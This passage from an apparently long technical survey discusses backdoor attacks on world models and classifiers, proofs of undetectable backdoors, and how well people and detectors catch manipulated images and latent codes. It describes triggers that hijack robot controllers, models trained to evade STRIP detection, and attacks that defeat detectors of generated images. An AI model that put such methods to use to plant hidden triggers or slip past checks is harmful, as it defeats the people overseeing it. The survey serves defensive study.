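Riaño and colleagues attacked LeWorldModel, which plans by comparing possible actions, and Dreamer, whose world model is a simulator for training a controller. The table gives success rates for LeWorldModel and task scores for Dreamer. Alignment compares the controller's action under the trigger with the attacker's. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no relation.

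| Task | Clean model | Altered model, no trigger | Altered model, trigger | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel: reaching with an arm | 81% | 78% | 11% | 0.95 |
| LeWorldModel: navigation | 88% | 87% | 29% | 0.89 |
| LeWorldModel: pushing a block | 90% | 82% | 1% | 0.88 |
| LeWorldModel: moving a cube | 72% | 67% | 25% | 0.69 |
| Dreamer: two-legged walking | 958 | 961 | 42 | 1.00 |
| Dreamer: cheetah running | 874 | 861 | 1 | 1.00 |
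| Dreamer: four-legged walking | 697 | 519 | 209 | 0.95 |
| Dreamer: two-legged running | 491 | 445 | 40 | 0.33 |

Without the trigger, most of the altered models performed almost as well as the clean ones. The clearest exception was four-legged walking, where the score fell by about a quarter, to 519. Even then, a user without a clean model for comparison might not know that the score was poor.

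The trigger alone does not explain the failures. When Riaño and colleagues showed the same patch to controllers trained on clean world models, the walking score stayed at 940 and the cheetah's fell only from 887 to 875. In one test of the reaching arm, the altered model followed the attacker's action only while the patch was visible. The arm then returned to its original goal and reached it every time, so someone watching would see a brief lapse followed by normal behaviour.

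In the two-legged running task, the attacker had prepared the model for walking, but the user trained the controller to run. Four of the six joints followed the attacker's action and the other two mostly moved the opposite way, which explains the low alignment. The robot still failed, so an attacker can cause damage without knowing the user's exact task.

A fainter trigger can make the alteration harder to hide. A change of hue in the robot's body, a blue tint over the whole picture and fairly strong noise all worked about as well as the patch. With fainter noise of at most 8/255, the attack still controlled 95% of the steps, but success without the trigger fell to 45% on average and varied widely between runs. The encoder could no longer reliably tell triggered pictures from clean ones, so the backdoor interfered with ordinary use.

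### What the checks on world models found

Riaño and colleagues also ran the tests that a cautious user might run on clean data, comparing the quality of reconstructions and predictions from four altered Dreamer models and seven clean ones. The median reconstruction PSNR was 29.9 decibels for the altered models and 30.6 for the clean ones. Three of the four altered models fell within the normal range on every measure, and the fourth was clearly abnormal.

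Four models are too few to estimate how often an altered model would pass. But an attacker can run the same tests before release and discard any model that fails them, so it is not very reassuring that one of the four was abnormal.

Dreamer's decoder might be more useful while an attack is under way. The altered encoder gives triggered pictures roughly the same code regardless of the scene, so the decoder would probably produce the same scene each time. Comparing that output with the camera picture would then reveal the attack. The tests on clean data can't confirm this because they contain no triggered pictures. LeWorldModel has no decoder, so it doesn't allow this comparison.

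A different check, STRIP, blends the camera picture with several ordinary ones and tests whether the planner's action changes. A strong trigger survives the blending, so the action stays the same. STRIP detected the red patch perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, but its AUC was 0.72 when the trigger was noise. The same test on the latent code scored 1.00 for both triggers. Riaño and colleagues then trained an altered model to evade the test on the code, and the AUC fell to 0.49, no better than guessing. The trigger still took control in 96% of episodes.

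Trigger inversion worked when the defender knew which region of the latent space the attacker had chosen. A real defender wouldn't know this, and without it the scores of clean and altered models overlapped too much to tell the models apart.

Repairing the model without finding the trigger was also difficult. After moderate retraining of LeWorldModel on clean data, the arm reached its goal 81% of the time without the trigger but only 8% with it. Aggressive retraining removed the backdoor from Dreamer but lowered its walking score from 961 to about 650 to 670. Even with perfect detection, a robot would need a safe fallback, because it can't simply decline to act when a check flags its camera picture.

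### Proofs that a backdoor can escape detection

These results all depend on the particular attacks and checks that researchers tried. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) instead proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors escape every practical check. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount.

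In their definition, an honest training procedure produces a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. The attacker's procedure produces a classifier h̃ and a key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a nearby input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor,

$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big|$$

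is negligible. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model. In the black-box version of the definition, the test can only send inputs and observe answers. In the white-box version, it also gets the complete description of the model, including every weight.

For the black-box version, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in the model produced by any training procedure. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The altered classifier treats part of its input as a digital signature and changes its answer only if the signature is valid. Without the key, nobody can produce a valid signature in a reasonable time, so testing more inputs doesn't help. Someone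 who can read the weights might notice the signature check, but still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor.

The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. The main construction applies to random Fourier features, a method that produces classifiers of the form

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\right)$$

The training procedure draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ from data. The attacker follows this procedure on the client's own data, except that the random numbers come from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the answer.

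A test that could spot the hidden pattern would also solve continuous learning with errors. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that this problem is as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use such lattice problems in systems meant to withstand quantum computers. A similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type, assumes that finding a sparse pattern in noisy data is hard. If someone found a fast algorithm for these problems, the proofs would no longer apply.

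With the white-box backdoor, anyone who sees one altered input next to its original can work out the key and use it on other inputs. The signature version avoids this weakness.

### How far the proofs reach

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why the white-box proof doesn't extend to ordinary pre-trained models. The proof requires a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, which provides a precise description of clean weights that pre-trained models lack. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements the original construction, but in the simple type of model that the proof already covers.

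Other researchers have tried to extend the result to larger models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a still impractical cryptographic method for hiding how a program works. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) considers deep networks under a stricter definition of undetectability, which requires the backdoor to stay hidden even from an inspector with unlimited computing power.

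Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The training procedure must learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule with the same accuracy. The attacker therefore can't teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

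This result concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender needs labelled examples of triggers, which are hard to get before an attack. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who supplies the finished model, because that attacker can set the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, as in the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove their theorems for classifiers with two possible answers. Proving the equivalent for a generator would require a new definition that specifies how different a picture must be to count as the attacker's, and whether the inspector may choose the latent code, the prompt or only the number of pictures. The signature idea seems likely to transfer, because StyleGAN's code of 512 numbers is large enough to hold a signature and the bypass that Rawat and colleagues describe already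 leaves ordinary outputs unchanged. The white-box proofs are much less likely to transfer directly, because modern generators have many layers and training adjusts all of them.

Goldwasser and colleagues' proposed defence doesn't transfer easily either. It adds random noise to an input many times and averages the classifier's answers, so that a small change to the input can no longer flip the result. This works only if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can make a larger change. Averaging the pictures a generator decodes from many nearby codes would also produce a blur. The attacker may even be free to supply any code, in which case the trigger doesn't have to be close to an ordinary code.

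## What do human viewers and automated output checks catch?

Papers on latent attacks usually show a few altered pictures and leave readers to judge how natural they look. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to judge, who spotted about four in five of the pictures that an attack had altered through a latent code. Automated checks can also do well until an attacker designs the attack to evade them. An attacker who wants to change the picture will find it hardest to evade a comparison of the output with the original input, but that check requires the original.

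### What eight viewers noticed

The attack encodes a photograph with Stable Diffusion's encoder and adjusts the latent code until an image classifier mislabels the decoded picture. A penalty discourages changing any pixel value by more than 16 levels out of 255. The attacker isn't trying to change what the picture shows.

The viewers saw one picture at a time, without the original beside it, and decided whether it was original or modified. The test set contained 50 clean photographs and 50 pictures from each of four attacks. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on nine classifiers, in which the attacker designed each attack using only one of them.

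| Pictures | Judged original | Average success against classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 91.5% | – |
| DiffAttack | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| GI-FGSM | 19.2% | 52.2% |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 19.0% | 89.9% |
| P2FA | 11.5% | 83.4% |

The viewers detected 81% of the pictures altered by Latent Transfer Attack, with a false-alarm rate of 8.5%. So altering a picture through a generative latent space doesn't by itself hide the alteration. But the viewers missed more than half of the pictures from DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model and fools fewer classifiers.

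Shaar and colleagues call the study a "directional signal" because it had so few viewers. Those viewers also knew they were looking for modifications, and the clean pictures they saw were ordinary photographs, not reconstructions. Encoding and decoding a photograph without an attack lowered its SSIM from 1 to 0.84, and the attack lowered it to 0.74. The viewers may partly have noticed reconstruction damage, in which case they would also have flagged many untampered outputs.

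### When nobody mentions tampering

Radiologists were much worse at spotting AI-generated X-rays before they knew to look for them. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that 17 radiologists first rated the technical quality of X-rays without knowing that ChatGPT had generated some of them. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% mentioned AI-generated images.

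Once the radiologists knew that some X-rays were fake, they classified 75% of the images correctly on average, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. Years of experience made no difference. The 75% is a share of answers, so comparing it with the 41% of radiologists who reported a problem before the warning doesn't measure the warning's effect. Still, most of the radiologists had examined fake X-rays closely enough to rate them without reporting anything wrong.

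### How well people recognise synthetic pictures

Studies of entirely synthetic pictures have had far more participants, but they test whether people can recognise generated pictures. Recognising one doesn't tell a viewer whether someone altered its code, because every decoded picture comes from a generative model. These studies are more useful as a guide to how many traces people can see in the output of modern generators.

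People's accuracy at telling AI-generated images from real ones varies widely between studies. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) report an average accuracy of 85.2% among 1,664 people who judged portraits from ChatGPT-4o, Imagen 3 and real photographers. Two-thirds of the portraits in their pool were synthetic, so if the test sampled that pool evenly, someone who always answered "AI" would have scored about 67%. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues found an accuracy of 62% among more than 12,500 participants in a Microsoft quiz, who did best on portraits and poorly on landscapes. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) chose difficult pictures, and 165 users averaged 54%.

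Overall accuracy combines two kinds of error, which some studies report separately. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* tested faces made with ChatGPT. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) compared everyday scenes with a harder set of special scenarios. *What you see is not what you get anymore* summarises an earlier 50,444-participant study of photographs.

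| Pictures | Source | Synthetic pictures recognised | Real pictures called synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT faces | *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* | 20% | 38% |
| Special scenarios | *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | 40% | 21% |
| Everyday scenes | *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | 58% | 20% |
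| Portraits and groups | Study summarised in *What you see is not what you get anymore* | 76% | 26% |

People called real faces synthetic almost twice as often as they called ChatGPT faces synthetic, so a face they flagged was more likely to be real than one they accepted.

An attacker can discard any pictures that look odd, so the results on difficult pictures are probably the better guide. People may also overestimate their ability to spot fakes. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) describes research in which highly realistic faces fooled even people with exceptional face-recognition skills. Kim and Kim found that more confident participants were more accurate, but people can be better than average and still overrate themselves.

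Training somewhat improves people's ability to tell synthetic pictures from real ones. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), 32 US intelligence analysts took a 30-minute course that pointed out patterns in seven real and 50 synthetic pictures. Their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, mainly because they wrongly flagged fewer real pictures. In *Bridging the Gap*, by contrast, seeing a few examples mainly raised the share of synthetic pictures that people caught, from 42% to 56%.

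### Classifier confidence

A system that already runs a classifier on its outputs can check the classifier's confidence at almost no cost. The usual check flags outputs about which the classifier is uncertain. With two possible labels, and a probability p for one of them, a common measure of uncertainty is the entropy

$$H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is highest, at 0.69, when p is 0.5, and zero when p is 0 or 1.

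This check flags high entropy, so it would probably pass the smiles that Creswell and colleagues altered. Their altered faces scored higher than the untouched ones, and entropy falls from 0.51 at a score of 0.79 to 0.10 at a score of 0.98. The system could flag unusually low entropy instead, but it would then also flag many unaltered faces with broad smiles.

High confidence does not rule out an attack either, as the classifier attack by Kos and colleagues showed. Neither team measured how often a confidence check detects attacks, with or without an adaptive attacker. In principle, an attacker who knows the threshold can aim for a typical score instead of the highest possible one, so confidence is a weak check on its own.

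### Comparing the output with the original

A program can compare an output with its original using measures such as PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS and flag any output that differs too much. Shaar and colleagues report these measures for several versions of their attack:

| Version | Average success against classifiers | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding and decoding only | 10.2% | 26.0 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
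| Gentler attack | 81.9% | 23.1 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Standard attack | 89.9% | 22.3 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Strongest attack | 98.2% | 19.8 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

On average, even the milder attack left images noticeably further from the originals than encoding and decoding alone did. But calculating a detection rate would also require knowing how much the results vary between images. A photograph of grass or gravel, for example, may reconstruct badly without any attack.

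If the checker also has a trusted encoder and decoder, they can run the original through them and compare the result with the output they received. This comparison excludes most of the ordinary reconstruction error. It detects tampering in transit and an altered decoder, but not an adversarial input, because the trusted encoder and decoder would produce the same false picture. To detect an adversarial input, the checker has to compare the output with the input directly.

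A small change can also have little effect on an average over the whole picture. Suppose a 512 × 512 colour picture normally reconstructs with every value off by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives a PSNR of 26.0 decibels. If an attacker alters a mouth of 20 × 10 pixels so that its 600 values are off by 0.3, the PSNR falls by only 0.1 decibels, though a person comparing the two pictures might see the difference immediately.

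The program could instead compare the pictures patch by patch, but the threshold for each patch would have to be much stricter than the threshold for a whole picture. A picture of this size contains about 1,300 patches of 20 × 10 pixels. If each clean patch had a 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm, and the patches were independent, about 73% of clean pictures would set off at least one.

An adaptive attacker who wants to change the picture's meaning has to change the picture, and can only hope that the program's measure gives the difference little weight. An attacker who targets a model that reads the latent code has more freedom, as the attacks on MedITok showed.

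### Encoding the output again

Another check encodes the decoded picture again and compares the new code with the one the decoder received. With encoder E, decoder D and received code z, it measures

$$\lVert E(D(z))-z\rVert$$

This requires the received code, so it goes slightly beyond output inspection.

In the invented system for skin lesions, the decoder used only the first of the code's two numbers. An attacker changed the code from (0.4, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.9), which changed the diagnosis but not the picture. If the encoder maps that picture back to (0.4, 0.2), the two codes differ by 0.7, so the check catches an attack that comparing pictures could not. If the attacker instead changes the code to (0.9, 0.2), the decoder draws a darker lesion, which the encoder may map back to (0.9, 0.2). The codes then match, so the check misses the attack, although anyone with the original photograph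 could see the change. The two checks complement each other, at least in this idealised system.

Kos and colleagues used a second encoding of this kind to score their attacks. They report that classifying the new codes improved the classifier's accuracy against the attacks by 60% on average.

A check could flag any picture whose label changes between the first code and the second. If the classifier gives the attacker's label to the first code, the success rates on handwritten digits suggest that this check would catch about 78% of the classifier attacks but only about a quarter of the code attacks. Kos and colleagues did not report the false-alarm rate, which is how often the label changes for clean pictures. They also didn't test an attack designed to keep the label the same, although the code attack usually kept it the same without being designed to.

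### Reconstruction error

Someone who has only the output can still encode and decode it and measure how much it changes. Several detectors use this to identify pictures from latent diffusion models, because an autoencoder usually reconstructs pictures from its own decoder more accurately than camera photographs. A low error therefore suggests that the picture is synthetic. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, tested three such detectors:

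- AEROBLADE measures the LPIPS distance between a picture and its reconstruction.
- HFI subtracts the error for a blurred copy of the picture, so that plain backgrounds have less influence.
- RDD also compares the error with that of a rotated copy, because rotation makes synthetic pictures harder to reconstruct but has little effect on real ones.

None of the detectors needs training, and each can use several autoencoders and take the lowest error. Demchenko and colleagues tested the detectors on 100 real photographs and 300 synthetic pictures from Midjourney, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Without an attack, the detectors worked well when the autoencoder suited the generator.

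The attacks made small changes to the synthetic pictures so that they would reconstruct badly, as camera photographs do. With changes of 3 or 4 levels out of 255, the AUC of all three detectors fell to 0.5 or below, no better than guessing. RDD was slightly more robust than the others. An attack designed for one autoencoder also worked against detectors that used a different one, and neither JPEG compression nor blurring restored reliable detection.

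Demchenko and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible, but their similarity measures give conflicting results. At 3 levels, the attack that directly targeted the reconstruction error had an SSIM of about 0.96, indicating a very similar picture, but an LPIPS of about 0.38, indicating a substantial difference. The other attack, which moved the latent code, had an LPIPS of about 0.24. The researchers acknowledge that the more effective attack is also more noticeable.

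One part of RDD, which measures how well Stable Diffusion's U-Net can remove noise from a picture's code, worked better under attack. On 100 Midjourney pictures, its AUC was close to 0.5 without an attack but rose as the attack's changes grew, because they pushed the pictures away from what the model had learned. This suggests that an attacker who evades one check may trigger another. But the attack did not target this score, so the result doesn't show what an attacker who did target it could do.

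These detectors wouldn't distinguish a tampered code from a clean one if both decode to ordinary pictures, because both would have a low reconstruction error. A defender could instead treat an unusually high error as a sign of a damaged or unusual code. An attacker would then want to lower the error, but the experiments by Demchenko and colleagues measure only how easily an attacker can raise it.

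### Detectors of generated images

Most detectors of generated images are classifiers trained on real and synthetic pictures. They can be extremely accurate on pictures from the generator they were trained on and fail on others. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that a detector called SRM, trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, was 99.8% accurate on that generator's pictures but only 0.4% accurate on a set of photorealistic pictures from the newer generator Flux. General-purpose models are also unreliable. RSNA reports that four models that can read pictures, including GPT-5, scored between 57% and 85% on the ChatGPT X-rays.

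Zhou and colleagues then attacked two detectors by changing only the random noise that Stable Diffusion starts from, leaving the prompt and the model's weights alone. Stable Diffusion gradually turns this noise into the latent code of a picture. The generator could have produced the resulting picture by chance, and the picture lacks the added pixel noise that other attacks leave behind.

Both detectors initially classified the pictures for all 1,000 prompts as synthetic. For every prompt, Zhou and colleagues found several starting points that they could alter to make the detector classify the picture as real, often in about ten steps. They inspected the pictures and judged that they were still coherent and matched their prompts. These results are stronger evidence than the altered smiles were that a latent attack can produce pictures that both look ordinary and defeat an automated check.

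Retraining one detector on the successful attacks made it considerably more robust. In a new test with 100 prompts, the attack succeeded 75% of the time against the original detector and 25% of the time against the retrained one, and the average number of steps rose from about 44 to 161. The original detector failed less often than in the first test, probably because each prompt had fewer chances. Zhou and colleagues ran the new attack directly against the retrained detector, so 25% is the success rate of an adaptive attacker.

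The retrained detector also generalised better, and its average accuracy on eight generators rose from 79.2% to 94.6%. It did worse on Chameleon, a collection of varied pictures from outside the laboratory, where it recognised 34% of the synthetic pictures and wrongly flagged about 10% of the real ones.

Attackers can sometimes fool a detector without access to its weights. Demchenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Carlini and Farid in which a trained detector's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.22 although the attacker had only a substitute model. If a system shows only decoded pictures, even a perfect detector would flag every output, tampered or not, because all of them are decoded. Such a detector could help a receiver who expects camera photographs, but not one who expects reconstructions and wants to know whether they are faithful.

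### A limit on detecting adversarial inputs

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to be sceptical of impressive detection results. A system that either labels a picture or rejects it as suspicious is robust at distance ε if it labels a clean picture x correctly and, for every altered picture within distance ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the picture.

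Such a system can be turned into a classifier that never rejects anything:

1. Take a picture x′ that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from x.
2. Search every picture within ε/2 of x′ for one that the system accepts. The search must succeed, because x itself is close enough.
3. Return the label of the accepted picture. It is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label must be correct.

A strong detector therefore implies a classifier that is robust at half the distance, and robust classifiers have proved very hard to build. The search this construction requires would take far too long in practice, so a fast detector could still exist even if no fast classifier is equally robust. But the construction needs no additional training data, so anyone who claims a strong detector is also claiming that the same data are enough for a highly robust classifier.

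Tramèr applied this reasoning to 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known. It seems more likely that their evaluations used weak attacks than that 12 teams unknowingly solved a much harder problem. The conference version (Tramèr, 2022) also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 implies a slow detector robust at ε.

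The argument applies when the detector sees only the possibly altered picture and the attacker can change that picture only by a limited amount. It doesn't apply to someone who compares the picture with the original, because that person has information the classifier lacks.

### When most alarms are false

Even a good detection rate can be of little use when attacks are rare. If a share π of the items is tampered with, and the check has a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

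$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose one item in a thousand is tampered with, and a check flags 90% of tampered items and 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 items, it flags 90 of the 100 tampered ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the check would have to flag only about 0.09% of clean items.

If half of the items in an experiment were tampered with, about 95% of the same check's alarms would be real. This is one reason a test with equal numbers of real and fake pictures can make a check seem more useful than it would be in practice.

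People could review the flagged items. If they performed like the eight viewers in Latent Transfer Attack, they would confirm 73 of the 90 real alarms and about 425 of the false ones, so about 15% of the confirmed alarms would be real. That would be a large improvement, but the estimate assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the program's. A blurry reconstruction that the program flags may well look suspicious to a person too.

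An adaptive attacker reduces real alarms but not false ones. If the program's detection rate fell from 90% to 20%, it would still flag 4,995 clean items but only 20 of the 100 tampered ones.

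## Is testing the latent codes stronger than testing the outputs?

In principle, the best test on latent codes is at least as good as the best test on outputs alone, because someone who has the codes and the decoder can decode the codes and run any output test. In practice, many code tests are much weaker than the best one, and researchers have made codes that pass standard statistical tests but decode to obviously wrong pictures. An attacker may even leave the overall distribution of codes unchanged, in which case only extra information, such as the original input, can reveal the tampering.

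### The most that any test can achieve

Let P be the distribution of clean codes and Q the distribution of tampered ones. A test flags some set A of codes. Its false-alarm rate f is P(A), the probability that a clean code falls in A, and its detection rate d is Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference that any set can produce:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A\,|Q(A)-P(A)|$$

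So for every test,

$$d-f\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

If the distance is 0, no test does better than flagging codes at random. If it is 1, some test catches every tampered code without a false alarm. At a distance of 0.3, a test with a false-alarm rate of 5% can catch at most 35% of tampered codes.

A tester can reach this limit by flagging every code that is more probable under Q than under P. This requires knowing both distributions, and a defender rarely knows Q.

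Suppose a system has only three codes, a, b and c. Clean messages use a 50% of the time, b 40% and c 10%. An attacker replaces some of the b's with c's, so that b appears 10% of the time and c 40%. The distance is 0.3. A tester who flags every c has a detection rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the difference between these rates equals the distance.

### Decoding can't add evidence

An output inspector flags some set of pictures. Someone with the codes can run each code through the same decoder D and flag it if the picture falls in that set. The two tests flag exactly the same items, so they have the same detection rate and the same false-alarm rate. Every test on outputs alone therefore has an equally good counterpart on codes:

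$$\mathrm{TV}(D(P),D(Q))\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

Here D(P) and D(Q) are the distributions of pictures decoded from clean and tampered codes. Statisticians call this the data-processing inequality.

The codes can be much more informative than the outputs. If b and c in the example decode to the same picture, the receiver sees the same two pictures, each half of the time, with or without the attack, so no test on the outputs can detect it. Real decoders come close to this in latent directions that barely affect the output. But if every code decodes to a different picture, the outputs contain as much evidence as the codes, though the inspector may have trouble extracting it.

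The inequality compares the best possible tests, so a crude test of the codes can easily do worse than a person looking at the outputs. For example, a simple check of the code's statistics might miss a shoe among pictures of faces, which anyone looking at the pictures would notice.

It also assumes that the output inspector has only the outputs. An inspector who also has the original input may detect a missing smile that someone with only the codes can't.

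Finally, the decoder must be the same in the clean and attacked cases. Wang and colleagues trained malicious decoders that receive ordinary codes, so the distance between clean and attacked codes is zero. A test on those codes can't detect the attack, whatever the pictures look like.

### Testing one number at a time

In an appendix, Creswell and colleagues propose testing codes against the VAE's prior. If training has worked well, they reason, each number in a clean code is standard normal, which means that it comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then lies between −2.807 and 2.807 with a probability of 99.5%. If an attacker adds δ to it, the probability that it falls outside this range is

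$$1-\Phi(2.807-\delta)+\Phi(-2.807-\delta)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. For shifts of 1, 2 and 5, this comes to about 0.04, 0.2 and 0.98.

The range test is much weaker than it could be for small shifts. The largest difference any test can achieve between its detection and false-alarm rates is the total variation distance between the original and shifted distributions. For a standard normal distribution shifted by δ, that distance is 2Φ(δ/2) − 1, or 0.38 for a shift of 1. The range test achieves a difference of only about 0.03.

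It also has a serious flaw when applied to a whole code. The codes in the smile experiments have 200 numbers, and Creswell and colleagues assume that these are independent. The probability that at least one number in a clean code falls outside the range is then

$$1-0.995^{200}\approx 0.63$$

A test that flagged a code whenever any of its numbers was out of range would flag 63% of clean codes. Creswell and colleagues consider each number separately and call the choice of 99.5% fairly arbitrary.

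To lower the false-alarm rate for the whole code to 5%, the tester has to widen the range to about ±3.66. A shifted number then falls outside the range with probability 0.004 for a shift of 1, 0.05 for a shift of 2, and 0.91 for a shift of 5.

Creswell and colleagues conclude, judging by the original range, that only two of their six attacks were likely to go undetected, both with the L2 penalty. They had chosen the L1 penalty to make attacks harder to notice by changing fewer numbers. But an attacker who changes fewer numbers may have to change each one more, and this test checks for large changes.

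Real codes may not follow the prior closely either. Creswell and colleagues trained the VAE with a weight of only 0.1 on the divergence term, which pulled the codes towards the prior less strongly than in a standard VAE. A tester would do better to measure the distribution of clean codes than to assume it matches the prior.

### Testing all the numbers together

Suppose an attacker adds 0.3 to every number in a code of 200 independent standard normal numbers. Each number now has a 0.7% chance of falling outside ±2.807, up from 0.5%, so checking one number at a time reveals almost nothing. But the whole code's shift has a length of 0.3 × √200, or about 4.24.

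One joint test uses the sum of the code's squared coordinates, which is equivalent to using its length. For clean codes, the sum has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20. The shift raises the mean by 200 × 0.3² = 18, to 218. Flagging sums above 234 gives a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of about 23%.

A tester who knows the direction of the shift can detect it far more reliably. If the shift is equal in every number, the tester adds up the numbers and divides by √200. The result is standard normal for clean codes and has a mean of 4.24 for tampered ones. Flagging results above 1.645 again gives a 5% false-alarm rate, but the detection rate is now Φ(4.24 − 1.645), or 99.5%.

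The table compares these tests with a third, which flags a code if any of its 200 numbers is above 3.66 or below -3.66. It also includes an attack that adds 5 to only one of those numbers. All three tests have a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Test | 0.3 added to all 200 numbers | 5 added to one number |
|---|---|---|
| Largest number | 8% | 91% |
| Length of the code | 23% | 33% |
| Known direction | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

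If the tester doesn't know the direction of the change, the better test depends on how widely the attacker spreads it across the code's numbers. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) gives the general pattern for codes of p numbers. To find a single shifted number reliably, a sum-of-squares test needs a shift of at least about p^(1/4), while a test of the largest number needs about √(2 ln p). For a Stable Diffusion code of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, these minimum shifts are about 11 and 4.4.

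They also prove that the sum-of-squares test is essentially the best available when the attacker changes at least √p numbers, which is 128 here. The test of the largest number is best when the attacker changes at most p^(1/4), or about 11. For attacks between these sizes, they recommend higher criticism, a test that counts how many numbers exceed each possible threshold and compares the counts with those expected by chance. Their proofs describe what happens as p grows without limit, so these figures are only a rough guide.

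### Finding the direction

A defender who has several tampered codes may not need to know the direction in advance. If an attacker adds 0.3 to every number in ten codes, averaging the codes leaves the shift at 0.3 but reduces the random variation by a factor of √10. Multiplying the average by √10 gives numbers that are standard normal apart from a shift of about 0.95. Their sum of squares has a mean of 380, above the threshold of 234, so a length test on the average detects the attack more than 99.99% of the time.

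Averaging works only if the shifts point the same way. If the attacker adds the shift to five codes and subtracts it from the other five, as someone switching expressions in both directions might, the shifts cancel out and the average doesn't change. Summing the squares of all 2,000 numbers instead would still catch about 86% of such batches at a 5% false-alarm rate, because squaring removes the signs.

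A defender may also be able to recover the direction from the model. Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, did this for diffusion models with backdoors. The trigger is a pattern r that the attacker adds to the random noise from which the model starts, so the noise plays the role of the latent code. Mo and colleagues estimate r from the altered model and then ask whether a given noise vector ε is more probable with the trigger or without it. If the trigger shifts the noise without changing its spread, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is

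$$\log\frac{p(\varepsilon\mid\text{trigger})}{p(\varepsilon\mid\text{clean})}=r\cdot\varepsilon-\tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2$$

This is a known-direction test, because it depends on the noise only through r · ε. Against three kinds of attack, it correctly classified 100% of both clean and triggered noise. Estimating the trigger took 11 to 25 minutes on one GPU, and each check then took about 3 milliseconds.

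Mo and colleagues also tried weakening the trigger to make it harder to find. Detection got worse when the trigger was very weak, for example at a tenth of its original strength in one attack. But the model could then no longer properly separate triggered noise from clean noise, and its ordinary pictures got so much worse that a person could easily notice. An attacker who evades the code test this way is therefore likely to be caught by inspecting the outputs. The detection method also relies on the attacker adding a fixed pattern, as all three attacks did.

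### Codes designed to look normal

Attackers can sometimes pass a test of the latent codes without weakening the attack. *DisDet* (Sui, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested the starting noise of diffusion models by comparing the histogram of its values with that of clean noise. The threshold let through 99.8% of clean noise and caught every trigger from two earlier attacks.

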